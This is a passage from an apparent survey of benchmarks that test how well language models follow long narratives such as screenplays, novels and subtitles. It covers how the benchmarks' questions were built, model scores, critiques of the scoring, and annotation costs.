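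### Out-of-date facts and limited knowledge

Most questions in earlier benchmarks, including LooGLE's questions about scripts, treat the text as complete. But a character's goals or beliefs can change within a few scenes. In *The Harbour Clock*, the brass key is in the kitchen clock after chapter 2 but not in chapter 31, when somebody opens the harbour gate with it. A model that retrieves only the chapter 2 passage has real evidence for an answer that is wrong by chapter 31.

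Characters can also know less than the audience. Suppose Ilse sleeps through the storm. The reader knows that somebody has taken the key, but a model speaking as Ilse the next morning should say it is in the clock, because she still believes it is. Earlier research also limited characters to what they know at a given chapter, according to a short survey in *ACTOR* (2026). STAGE combines this limit with tests of how characters change over a whole script.

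### From scenes to a timeline for each character

The family drama *August: Osage County*, about Barbara and her mother, Violet, shows how the researchers prepared each film:

1. A program divides the script into numbered scenes.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists the events and interactions in each scene, with the lines that support them. In scene 55, for instance, Barbara orders a search for Violet's pills after a family struggle.
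3. The model merges different names for the same person, place or object, and records how they are related.
4. It groups connected events within a scene into an episode with a setup, a development and an outcome. The struggle, the search and Barbara's announcement that she is running the household could form one episode.
5. It links episodes from different scenes into storylines. Each link records the situation before a change, the cause and the situation afterwards.
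6. It builds a timeline for each main character. At certain points, called checkpoints, the timeline records the character's state, meaning their goals, knowledge, relationships, identity and constraints. It also notes whether the character saw an event, heard about it, inferred it or doesn't know about it.

Part of Barbara's timeline looks like this:

| Checkpoint | What has happened | Barbara's state |
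|---|---|---|
| Scene 16 | She confronts Violet, then apologises and takes her hand | She is looking after the family and wants a reconciliation |
| Scene 55 | She orders the search for the pills and takes charge of the household | She openly challenges Violet's authority |
| Scene 75 | She learns that Violet withheld important information, and leaves | She considers the relationship over |

An average English script produces 175 episodes and about ten storylines. The researchers use these records to write the tasks and check the answers, but the tested models don't see them. In a trial with five scripts, the evidence for tasks written with the help of the records spanned an average of 46.5% of the script, compared with 9.2% for tasks a model wrote directly from the text.

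Seven team members with experience in screenwriting, directing or story consulting read all 5,010 draft questions, accepted 4,680, corrected 210 and replaced 120. For the other tasks they checked only samples. They verified 94.5% of 1,200 claims about characters' states, some only after correcting them, so more than one in 20 of the unchecked claims may be wrong. The team also made a second version of every script with changed names, to test whether models rely on recognising the film.

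### Updating a character's state

In the first task, the model receives a character's state at one checkpoint, along with notes on what has happened to that character since. It has to list up to eight facts that are true at the next checkpoint and up to four important developments. There are 2,925 checkpoints for 434 characters.

A program prepares the notes from pieces of the script, each at most 600 tokens long, so the tested model never reads the whole screenplay. The task therefore measures how well a model keeps a record up to date, but provides little evidence of how well it reads a long text.

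The main score is coverage. Each claim in the reference earns 1 point if the model's answer fully expresses it, half a point if the answer expresses part of it, and nothing otherwise. If the reference has five claims and the model covers three fully and one partly, coverage is 3.5/5, or 70%. A separate score, the contradiction rate, is the share of claims in the model's answer that conflict with the script.

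Every model does the task under two conditions. In a reference-state update, it always starts from the correct state at the previous checkpoint. In an autoregressive state update, it starts from its own previous answer. Suppose a model fails to record at scene 55 that Barbara has taken charge of the household. With a reference-state update, the correct record replaces the faulty one before the model continues to scene 75. With an autoregressive update, the omission stays in the record and may affect later answers. The notes and instructions are the same, so the difference measures accumulated error:

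accumulated error = coverage from the correct earlier state − coverage from the model's own earlier state

The table gives coverage of developments, which STAGE uses for this comparison, and coverage of current states from the correct start.

| Model | Current states, correct start | Developments, correct start | Developments, own earlier answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5% | 78.8% | 76.5% | 2.3 |
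| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2% | 73.5% | 71.0% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 66.5% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1% | 62.8% | 57.6% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (open) | 61.8% | 65.4% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 54.6% | 52.3% | 44.8% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 48.2% | 42.5% | 31.0% | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 42.1% | 36.8% | 23.2% | 13.6 |

All eight models lost coverage when they had to rely on their own earlier answers, and the smallest lost the most. The evidence that errors accumulated is weak for the strongest models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost 2.9 points on average, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 7.4.

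Models left things out far more often than they contradicted the script. Only about 0.4% of GPT-5.5's claims about current states contradicted it under either condition, although the model missed about a quarter of the reference facts. *STAGE* calls these omissions silent forgetting. Some may instead reflect a different choice of facts, since a model can list eight true facts about Barbara and still miss the ones in the reference.

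### Questions across scenes

The 5,010 questions cover characters, causes, the order of events, relationships, turning points and what happens in particular scenes. One asks how Barbara goes from trying to calm a family crisis to taking control of the house and finally breaking with Violet. The evidence is in scenes 16, 54, 55, 61 and 75. The question already states the three stages, but the model has to supply the events that connect them.

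In the main test, a search program gives the model the eight best-matching passages, of up to 600 tokens each. The model answers every question five times. Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. In the last column, a question counts as solved if at least one of its five answers is right. Only one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6, received the whole screenplay.

| Model | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in five |
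|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Kimi 2.6, whole screenplay | 50.6% | 62.7% |

*STAGE* interprets the gap between the two scores as a sign that models use evidence inconsistently, but the gap is small with retrieved passages. When GPT-5.5 got a question right at least once, it was right in 96% of its attempts (62.5/65.0). Most of its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. Kimi was less consistent, at 81%. Nobody tested Kimi with retrieved passages, so these results can't show whether reading the whole script helps or hurts.

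Search failures explain some of the errors. GPT-5.5 answered 72.9% of questions correctly when the passages covered every scene marked as evidence, 53.7% when they covered only some, and 29.4% when they covered none. But even with all the scenes, it got only 48.9% of questions about the order of events right.

Kimi misinterpreted parts of the script even when it had the full text. It took a scene in which a creature bursts from someone's chest to be a nightmare or flashback, although the script describes it as really happening.

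The researchers also tried search programs that organise the script as a network of linked people and events, or let the model explore it step by step. All did worse than the simple search. LightRAG, the best of them with GPT-5.5, averaged 47.9% accuracy. Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative World Model*, got the opposite result with a network designed for fiction, which records who knows a secret and when they learned it. On their questions about changing stories, it did far better than ordinary retrieval and GraphRAG, one of the general-purpose networks that did poorly in STAGE. A network may therefore help only if it tracks time and what characters know.

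### Speaking as the character

In the third task, the model answers a question in the voice of a character at a checkpoint in the script. For example, after the search for the pills, someone tells Barbara that Violet still insists she owns the house. An acceptable reply is "She can insist all she wants. I'm running things now." Twenty scenes later, someone suggests that leaving won't make Barbara any different from her mother, and she should firmly reject the comparison. The task has 5,425 single exchanges and 866 longer conversations.

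The judge gives each reply four scores from 1 to 5: for how well it fits the character, how natural it sounds, whether it stays within what the character knows, and whether it uses the character's memories accurately. The amount of memory a model received had little effect on the first three scores but a large effect on accuracy:

| Model | Character description only | Five retrieved memories | All memories up to that point |
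|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.82 | 4.44 | 4.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.80 | 4.37 | 4.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 4.31 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.76 | 4.19 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.53 | 3.24 | 3.62 |

With five retrieved memories, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored above 4.9 on the other three measures, which leaves almost no room for newer models to improve. The high scores for staying within a character's knowledge are also less impressive than they look, because the model receives only memories the character already has. It can reveal a later event only by guessing or by remembering the film from training.

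Longer conversations are harder. With all the memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.19 for accuracy, GPT-5.5 3.72 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.52.

A fluent reply can also be irrelevant. GPT-5.5 played Ivy, another character in *August: Osage County*, and had to say whether leaving for New York with Charles was wise. It replied, "Is she clean, or not?", a line from an earlier scene about someone else's sobriety. The judge gave the reply 5 for naturalness and 1 for fitting the character.

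### Agreement between the judge and people

DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the outputs for all three tasks. Two people independently marked 1,000 of the same outputs, and a third settled their disagreements. The model's judgments matched the final human marks in 90.3% of cases, almost as often as the two people agreed with each other (91.7%).

| Task | Outputs checked | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
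| Updating a character's state | 200 | 90.2% | 0.82 |
| Questions across scenes | 500 | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Speaking as the character | 300 | 85.8% | 0.76 |

This is good evidence that the judge applies the references much as a person would. But the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also drafted those references. If it got a scene wrong when building a timeline, it could later reject a correct answer for not matching that error. The risk is lowest for the questions, because people checked every one.

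### Questions whose answers change during a novel

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models track changing facts in the text of novels rather than in prepared notes. The model receives a book in chunks of 2,000 tokens and answers the same multiple-choice questions after each one. A question about *The Harbour Clock* might be where the brass key is. The 870 questions cover 39 novels averaging 150,600 tokens, and the right answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average. Freelancers who knew the books checked the answers at every step.

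Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer for the current point in the story 76.7% of the time, slightly more often than the newer Gemini 3 Pro (75.5%). The best open model, Qwen3-235B, reached 64.7%. Questions were harder when their answers changed often. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on these, compared with 83.7% on questions whose answers rarely changed. Some models changed their answers when nothing relevant had happened, while others kept an old answer after it was no longer correct.

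### TLDM: comparing a whole novel with its chapters

TLDM, the benchmark from *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025), has no human answers. It uses 40 public-domain novels, ten in each of four length groups from under 32,000 to over 128,000 tokens. Models have to summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

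The model first does each task one chapter at a time, and a program combines the results, for example by adding up the time that passes in each chapter. The model then does the same tasks with the whole novel. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two sets of answers match. The table compares scores on the shortest and longest novels for the four models that could read both.

| Model | Plot, shortest → longest | Locations, shortest → longest | Elapsed time, shortest → longest |
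|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.12 → 0.05 | 0.55 → 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.45 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models they tested kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, and they repeat this in the March 2026 version. The plot scores don't support such a broad claim, since three of these four models did as well on the longest novels as on the shortest. Scores for locations did fall, but they were already very low for short novels.

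The two answers can match and both be wrong. If five years pass between chapters 10 and 11, adding up the time in each chapter could miss them, and a model that included those years when reading the whole book would lose points. Models also scored about as well on the time task when they received only the title and author, which is another reason to doubt it. All seven models date from early 2025, and there appear to be no TLDM scores for the leading models of late 2026.

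### CineSubBench: films without stage directions

A screenplay names the speakers and describes the action, while subtitles usually contain only the dialogue and the time of each line. *CineSubBench*, by Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026), tests how much of a film a model can reconstruct from its subtitles. It covers 1,012 films with subtitles in English, Arabic, Indonesian, Persian, Romanian and Vietnamese. The average file has 40,000 to 45,000 tokens, about as many as a STAGE script, and the longest has 144,000.

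Models perform seven tasks. They write the film's premise, its main message and a full synopsis, predict its genres, a suitable minimum age and its official rating in ten countries, and find lines that contain bad language. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores the written answers from 1 to 5 against references. The table gives averages over the six languages for five of the nine models.

| Model | Premise | Full synopsis | Main message |
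|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.16 | 3.34 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.10 | 3.40 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 3.91 | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.45 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | 2.21 | 1.67 | 2.20 |

Every model was better at giving the premise than at telling the whole story. According to the judge, 79.7% of the synopses left out a major event and 71.1% invented one. On the three writing tasks, every model had its lowest average score with Persian subtitles. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell only from 3.56 in English to 3.41 in Persian, but Llama 4 Scout's fell from 2.26 to 1.79.

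The figures for omitted and invented events probably overstate the models' mistakes. A killing without dialogue may not appear in the subtitles, and more than half of the reference synopses exceed the models' 1,200-token output limit. The judge also checks events only against the reference, as in BookSum, so it may count a real event as invented. Nayeem and colleagues found that a second judge almost always scored within one point of the first, but the second judge could make the same mistake if it relied on the same reference.

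## SagaScale: machine-written questions, and reading a book versus searching it

A language model wrote all 1,124 questions in SagaScale, which cover 103 complete novels. The novels average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese, several times the length of a script in STAGE. *SagaScale* compares three ways of using a book: reading all of it, reading a few passages from one search, and searching repeatedly. With the best model of 2025, reading the whole book clearly worked best. By November 2026, a strong searching agent had come much closer to matching that approach.

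The 77 English and 26 Chinese novels range in length from *The Invisible Man*, with 69,000 tokens, to *Les Misérables*, with 808,000. The number of questions per book varies from one about *Jane Eyre* to 55 about *The Three-Body Problem*.

### From an encyclopaedia article to a question

The SagaScale team produced the questions in six steps:

1. A program takes the sections of each novel's page on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia. A language model keeps those that summarise the story and discards criticism and information about adaptations.
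2. A model breaks each section into short statements, and a search program finds the three passages of the novel that best match each statement.
3. DeepSeek-R1 receives the section and the passages, and writes questions. Its instructions call for multi-hop questions with a number, a name or a short phrase as the answer.
4. A version of GPT-4o with web search checks each question and answer. The team keeps only those it can confirm.
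5. Another model extracts the question's keywords, and a program counts the Google results for them. The team drops questions with very low counts.
6. Four models try to answer without the book. The team drops any question that at least one of them gets right.

About one question in ten was kept. The team then checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that all were answerable from the book and 95 were fully correct. One example in the paper is about Toad's escape on a railway engine but is labelled as coming from *Oliver Twist*. Toad is a character in *The Wind in the Willows*, which is also in the collection. The mistake may be only in the paper, but if it is also in the data, the tested models were given the wrong book for that question.

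The encyclopaedia lets DeepSeek-R1 write harder questions than it could from the novel alone. Suppose the article on *The Harbour Clock* mentions that the key Ilse hid in the kitchen clock later opens the harbour gate. That sentence connects chapter 2 with chapter 31, so DeepSeek-R1 can write a question about where she hid the key, even if it would have missed the connection in 134,000 tokens of text. The tested model gets only the novel and must make the connection itself. Without the article, DeepSeek-R1's reference answers would also be wrong wherever it had misread the book.

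NarrativeQA's annotators had the same advantage from plot summaries, but they never saw the stories. DeepSeek-R1 also gets passages from the novel, so it can write questions about details that the summary leaves out. The questions still start from what an encyclopaedia's contributors chose to mention. The web check narrows them further by removing any question whose answer GPT-4o can't find online. Later models may therefore have learned the remaining answers in training, although no model tested in 2025 got more than 11.7% right without the book.

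### What the popularity filter may distort

The keyword count is meant to remove questions that nobody would ask. For each novel, the team kept questions with at least 0.01% as many search results as the top question about that book. If the top question had 500 million results, the threshold would be:

500,000,000 × 0.0001 = 50,000

One question that passed is how many children Dr Holmes has in *Mrs Dalloway*. One that failed is which direction travellers must take for the easier route between Burgdale and Shadowy Vale in *The Roots of the Mountains*.

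The second question is more obscure, but the count measures how common the keywords are, not how many readers have wondered about the answer. Many pages about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson contain the words "Dr" and "Holmes", while few pages mention Burgdale because it is an invented place. Questions that name several people and places also tend to get fewer results than questions that name one person. The filter may therefore favour short questions about characters with common names, and remove some of the multi-step questions and questions about minor details that make a long book hard to search.

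### Full-context reading against one search or several

In the full-context test, the model received the whole novel and one question. For single retrieval, a search program gave it the three best-matching passages of 512 tokens each. For agentic retrieval, the model wrote its own search queries, up to eight per question, and received three passages each time. Even an agent that used every search saw only a small part of the book:

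8 × 3 × 512 = 12,288 tokens, or about 5% of an average English novel

GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed closely with people on a sample of 100, with a kappa of 0.92.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Single retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
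| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| o1 | 200,000 | 51.4% | 61.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 47.6% | 64.8% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128,000 | 48.8% | 40.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 45.8% | 53.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32,000 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% |

The very low scores in the last column say almost nothing about how well those models read. The team did not truncate novels, and counted every question about a book that didn't fit as a failure. Only 165 of the 1,124 questions are about books under 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 answered 53.3% of the questions it could attempt, which gives an overall score of:

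165 / 1,124 × 53.3% = 7.8%

A fairer comparison uses only the books that fit in each model's context window. The scores of the million-token models stay the same, because every novel fits in their windows.

| Model, on books that fit | Single retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 53.5% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
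| o1 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% |
| Average of all 14 model settings | 51.5% | 58.0% | 62.4% |

Full-context reading had the highest average, but it was the best method in only seven of the 14 settings. Some of its losses were largely due to formatting errors rather than poor understanding. After reading a whole novel, o1 failed to put its answer in the required format 31.1% of the time. If the benchmark counted those answers as wrong, o1 got 75% of its correctly formatted answers right (51.7/68.9), well above its score with agentic retrieval. Sonnet 4, a smaller Claude model, had a similar problem.

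Longer books were harder with all three methods. Average accuracy was five to seven points lower over the whole collection than over books of up to 128,000 tokens. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it read the full text, had stable accuracy at every length.

### Why some models search badly

With single retrieval, every model scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, because they all depended on the same three passages. On two thirds of the questions, either every model was right or every model was wrong. Scores varied more with agentic retrieval, and at least one agent solved 72.6% of the questions that no model had solved with a single search.

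To search well, a model also has to recognise when it doesn't yet know the answer. The SagaScale team describe this with a simple formula. After each search, suppose the model gives a right answer with probability a, gives a wrong one with probability e, and otherwise searches again. If every search is independent and there is no limit on their number, its final accuracy is:

accuracy = a / (a + e)

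Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of answering correctly after each search, and search again if they don't answer. A cautious model with a 10% chance of answering wrongly after each search would have a final accuracy of 0.3/0.4, or 75%, while a hasty one with a 30% chance would have a final accuracy of 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If only one search were allowed, both would score 30%.

Real searches are not independent, since an agent that has failed several times probably has a hard question, but the results still fit the general idea. Models that gave fewer wrong answers in the single-search test tended to score slightly lower on that test but higher as agents (a rank correlation of 0.6). DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.5 points when it could search repeatedly, and 59.7% of the answers it gave as an agent were wrong.

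### NovelHopQA: questions built from linked paragraphs

Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *NovelHopQA*, also used machine-written questions, but controlled how many paragraphs each one needs. They took 83 novels from Project Gutenberg and had GPT-4o mini suggest keywords for important people, places and objects in each. A program picks a paragraph that contains one of these keywords, and GPT-4o writes a question about it. The program then adds another paragraph that contains the same keyword and a related one, and GPT-4o rewrites the question to cover both paragraphs. They can repeat this step until the question covers four paragraphs. The benchmark has 1,000 questions for each number of paragraphs from one to four. The tested model reads an excerpt of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens that contains all the evidence.

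| Paragraphs needed | Average of seven models, 64,000 tokens | Average, 128,000 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 128,000 tokens | Average, seven retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 81.7% | 89.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 73.5% | 84.7% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 72.0% | 82.2% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 68.9% | 78.6% | 43.8% |

Going from one paragraph to four lowered the models' scores by about 13 points, while doubling the excerpt's length lowered them by about five. Retrieval did far worse than reading, but the comparison is not quite fair because the search program had to search the whole novel, whereas the models reading an excerpt were guaranteed to have the right part of the book. The keywords appear at least 50 times per novel, so a question about one paragraph can resemble dozens of others.

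The questions have weaknesses too. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to list four malfunctions of a telescope, but the question already mentions three of them. Gupta and colleagues write that they removed every question that any of the seven models missed when given only the evidence. But they removed about 40 questions per thousand, while the weakest model alone missed more than 90 per thousand. The evidence for a four-paragraph question averages only 917 tokens, so NovelHopQA mostly tests whether a model can find and combine a few short passages.

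### A small trained agent against full-context reading

Both benchmarks are part of the largest recent comparison of reading and searching, the November 2026 study *MEMENTO*. Zhang and colleagues combined 4,708 test questions from LiteraryQA, NovelHopQA, NovelQA and the English half of SagaScale. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to search books while holding at most about 20,000 tokens in its context window.

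The agent can search by meaning, search for exact words, read any range of lines, and write short notes on what it has found. When its context window fills, the program removes older material but keeps the notes. If the agent gives an answer with low confidence, the program returns it to an earlier note and has it try again.

Qwen3-8B did not take useful notes at first, so Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.3, a much larger open model, search for answers to the training questions and then add notes to its successful attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 6,000 of these attempts, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, well-placed notes and accurate estimates of its own confidence.

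| System | LiteraryQA | NovelHopQA | NovelQA | SagaScale | All questions | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, whole book | 76.6% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 74.3% | $1,270 |
| GLM-5.3, searching | 71.2% | 43.4% | 72.1% | 91.9% | 69.3% | $448 |
| Qwen3-8B, searching, after training | 70.2% | 72.8% | 64.9% | 70.3% | 67.8% | $48 |
| GPT-5.5, whole book | 51.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 51.4% | 56.7% | $2,577 |
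| Qwen3-8B, searching, before training | 35.2% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 37.8% | 36.9% | $37 |
| GPT-5.5, searching | 10.0% | 9.0% | 19.2% | 16.2% | 13.1% | $2,606 |

The trained agent came within 6.5 points of GLM-5.3 given the whole book, at about one cent per question instead of 27. That excludes training, which took roughly 1,000 GPU hours, or about $8,000 at the study's rate of $8 an hour. The agent would have to answer about 31,000 questions to save that much. The study also calculates costs differently for GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's prices, than for the open models, using the cost of renting hardware.

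GLM-5.3 scored five points higher overall when it read than when it searched. NovelHopQA accounts for about three of those points, although it supplies only 9% of the questions. Searching can still work on NovelHopQA, since the trained agent scored 72.8% there. But that agent had practised on other questions from the same benchmark, which probably taught it what they were like. It had no such practice on NovelQA, where it scored seven points lower than GLM-5.3 did when it searched.

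The SagaScale column deserves little weight. It covers only 37 questions, so GLM-5.3's apparent 16-point advantage from searching amounts to six answers.

GPT-5.5's scores are weak evidence of the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues tested it on at most 100 questions per benchmark, which gives each score a standard error of about five points. They also limited its input to 204,800 tokens and cut off the ends of longer books. Truncation can't fully explain its 51.0% on LiteraryQA, though, because that benchmark comes from NarrativeQA, whose stories average about 83,000 tokens.

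GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1% as an agent, mostly because of the test software. Only 21.4% of its attempts ended with an answer in the required format, and correcting for this raised its score to 57.1%. It also never used the note tool, so it lost its findings whenever the program cleared its context window. OpenAI says the newer GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows in Codex, the company's coding agent, and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

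A correct answer from the trained agent doesn't always show careful reading either. In one published attempt, the agent must say where Josiah travels after his health improves in Elinor Glyn's *Beyond the Rocks*. Its first note attributes the novel to Marie Corelli. It answers "New York" with low confidence, goes back, and eventually answers "Paris", which the judge accepts. Before giving that answer, it mostly speculates about what a quiz would ask.

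The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published results on these benchmarks either. The closest result is from a synthetic test in which a model must find particular items among eight similar ones. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs up to a million. The model can evidently locate text anywhere in a long input, but no one has measured how well it understands a novel of that length.

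### What a score measures when an agent can search

GLM-5.3 scored 72.1% on NovelQA by searching the books and 71.9% by reading them whole. The cheaper method is therefore better for someone who just wants answers, but researchers can no longer take a high score as evidence that a model can follow a long text, since it can score as well by searching.

The totals could also hide different strengths. An exact-word search can easily count how often a phrase appears in a novel. It helps less with NovelQA's question about how often Kitty kisses Walter, because an author can describe a kiss without using the word.

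*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent finds its answers. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini the novels from InfinityBench as files to explore in Codex. It scored 89% on the multiple-choice questions and 74 out of 100 on the open-ended English ones, under a scoring rule based on InfinityBench's own. GPT-4 had scored 67% and 22 in 2024. The agent searched for the names in each question and read only the passages around them. It also recognised at least one famous novel, even though the names in that book had been changed.

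When the agent had to search 20 books at once, its score on open English questions fell to 26, although each question still concerned a single book. An index with a short description of every chapter raised the score to 46. On multiple-choice questions, the agent still scored 72% without the index and often answered after only a few steps, which suggests that it had learned about some of the novels in training.

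The software around the model also affects the score. On the Chinese novels, GPT-5.4 mini scored 87 in Codex but 69 in another agent program, Pi. An agent's score therefore depends on the model, search tools and instructions together, and two models are comparable only if they use the same tools and instructions. More elaborate search doesn't guarantee a better result. Singh and Weems got 55.7% of their NovelQA questions right overall by picking chapters first and 56.8% with a plain search, a difference small enough to be chance.

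A benchmark can test finding evidence separately from understanding it if it records where the evidence is. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) does this with CrossChapterQA, a set of 1,853 questions that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 14 public-domain books. The dataset lists the two to six chapters needed to answer each question. For half of the questions, those chapters span at least 49% of the book.

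One question about *Black Beauty* is which cough the narrator hears three times, and what it comes to mean. The cough is Ginger's, another horse whose health declines over chapters 16, 24 and 40. The researchers' first retrieval program found none of these chapters. It returned two passages about a different character's cough, and the model answered about him.

Finding more of the right chapters did not always improve the answers. On 80 *Black Beauty* questions, the second version of the program found an average of 52% of the required chapters and the third found 69%, but the share of answers that a model judged completely wrong rose from 22% to 40%. The third version added a step to check the evidence, which often rejected correct passages because they didn't use the question's wording. A later version found 71% of the chapters and reduced the share of completely wrong answers to 21%. Sumit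 and colleagues could not have distinguished a failed search from a failure to use the retrieved text if they had looked only at the final answers.

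## Annotation cost, copyright and memorised books

Annotators have to know a novel to write questions about it, and reading one takes a working day or more. This is one reason the SagaScale team had a model write the questions. Benchmark makers who use human writers have mostly recruited people who had already read the books. Benchmark makers also have to choose between old books, which models may have memorised, and new ones, which copyright prevents them from sharing.

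### What a question costs

Wang and colleagues paid $1.11 to $1.39 for each NovelQA question, about $3,500 in all. A fast annotator wrote five or six an hour and so earned $5.56 to $8.34, at least twice the local minimum wage. The team kept 79.4% of the questions, so annotators must have written about 2,900 to produce the final 2,305. The cost per kept question was:

$3,500 / 2,305 = $1.52

This covers the writing but not the reading, because the students already knew the books. An average novel in the benchmark has about 200,000 tokens, or 150,000 words. At an assumed speed of 250 words a minute, or 15,000 an hour, one reader per novel would have needed:

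89 × 150,000 / 15,000 = 890 hours

At the students' wage, the reading would have cost another $4,900 to $7,400, raising the price of each question kept to between $3.70 and $4.70. The assumed reading speed may be too fast. Karpinska and colleagues estimate that an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read, or 160 to 205 words a minute for a book of NoCha's average length. Their annotators also earned more than the students, about $18 to $30 an hour. At those rates, 890 hours of reading would cost $16,000 to $26,700.

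The table compares four projects that paid people who already knew the documents. Amounts for LongBench v2, a benchmark described below, are converted at 7.3 yuan to the dollar.

| Project | Pay | Total | Items | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | $1.11–$1.39 per question | $3,500 | 2,305 questions | $1.52 |
| FABLES | about $200 per book | $5,200 | 3,158 checked claims | $1.65 |
| NoCha | $3–$5 per pair | $3,330 | 1,001 pairs of claims | $3.33 |
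| LongBench v2 | $14–$27 per question | $13,700 | 503 questions | $27 |

These totals don't include the researchers' own work. At the annotators' hourly rate, the 320 hours that two NoCha researchers spent on the claims would have cost $5,760 to $9,600, more than the team paid all its annotators. Running the closed models also cost about $8,000.

Shorter documents make it practical to pay people to read them. Li and colleagues sampled 140 documents for LooGLE's long-dependency questions and had two students read each one. If the documents averaged 15,000 words, the reading took about 280 hours at 250 words a minute, or 15 minutes for each of the 1,101 final questions. The same calculation for NovelQA gives 23 minutes per question. The difference is small because a novel has enough material for 26 questions, while a LooGLE document provided about eight.

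The second reading was worth paying for in LooGLE, where answerers flagged 206 of the first 1,137 questions (18%) as breaking the rules and the questioners then revised them. The two readers agreed on 81.88% of the answers. Agreement was easier in NovelQA because second readers chose among four options, so its kappa of 0.946 is less impressive than it looks. These readers needed at most two or three hours per novel because they had read it before.

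A benchmark may lack a human score if nobody has already read its texts. Sun and colleagues could not afford to have people read ChapterBreak's long prefixes, so it is unclear how many of its items a person could solve.

Relying on annotators who have already read the books also affects which books a benchmark contains. NovelQA's annotators were students who knew famous novels from their studies, and NoCha's had read mostly mysteries, thrillers, romances and fantasy.

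### LongBench v2: paying for length and difficulty

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, spent far more per question because they wanted questions that were hard even for experts. The benchmark has 503 multiple-choice questions about single documents, sets of documents, manuals, conversation histories, computer code and tables. The texts range from 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. The 97 annotators, who held degrees or were studying for them, uploaded documents they had read or used themselves. Each question then went through these steps:

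1. The annotator writes a question with four options, the correct answer and the evidence. The guidelines forbid simple look-ups, trick questions and questions that require counting large numbers.
2. Three fairly weak models, including GPT-4o mini, answer it with the document. If all three are right, the annotator has to make it harder.
3. One of 24 expert reviewers tries to answer it, with the help of a search function. If the reviewer succeeds within three minutes, the question is too easy. After 15 minutes, the reviewer may give up.
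4. The reviewer sees the official answer and the evidence, and rejects the question if the answer is wrong or debatable. The annotator can revise a rejected question up to five times.

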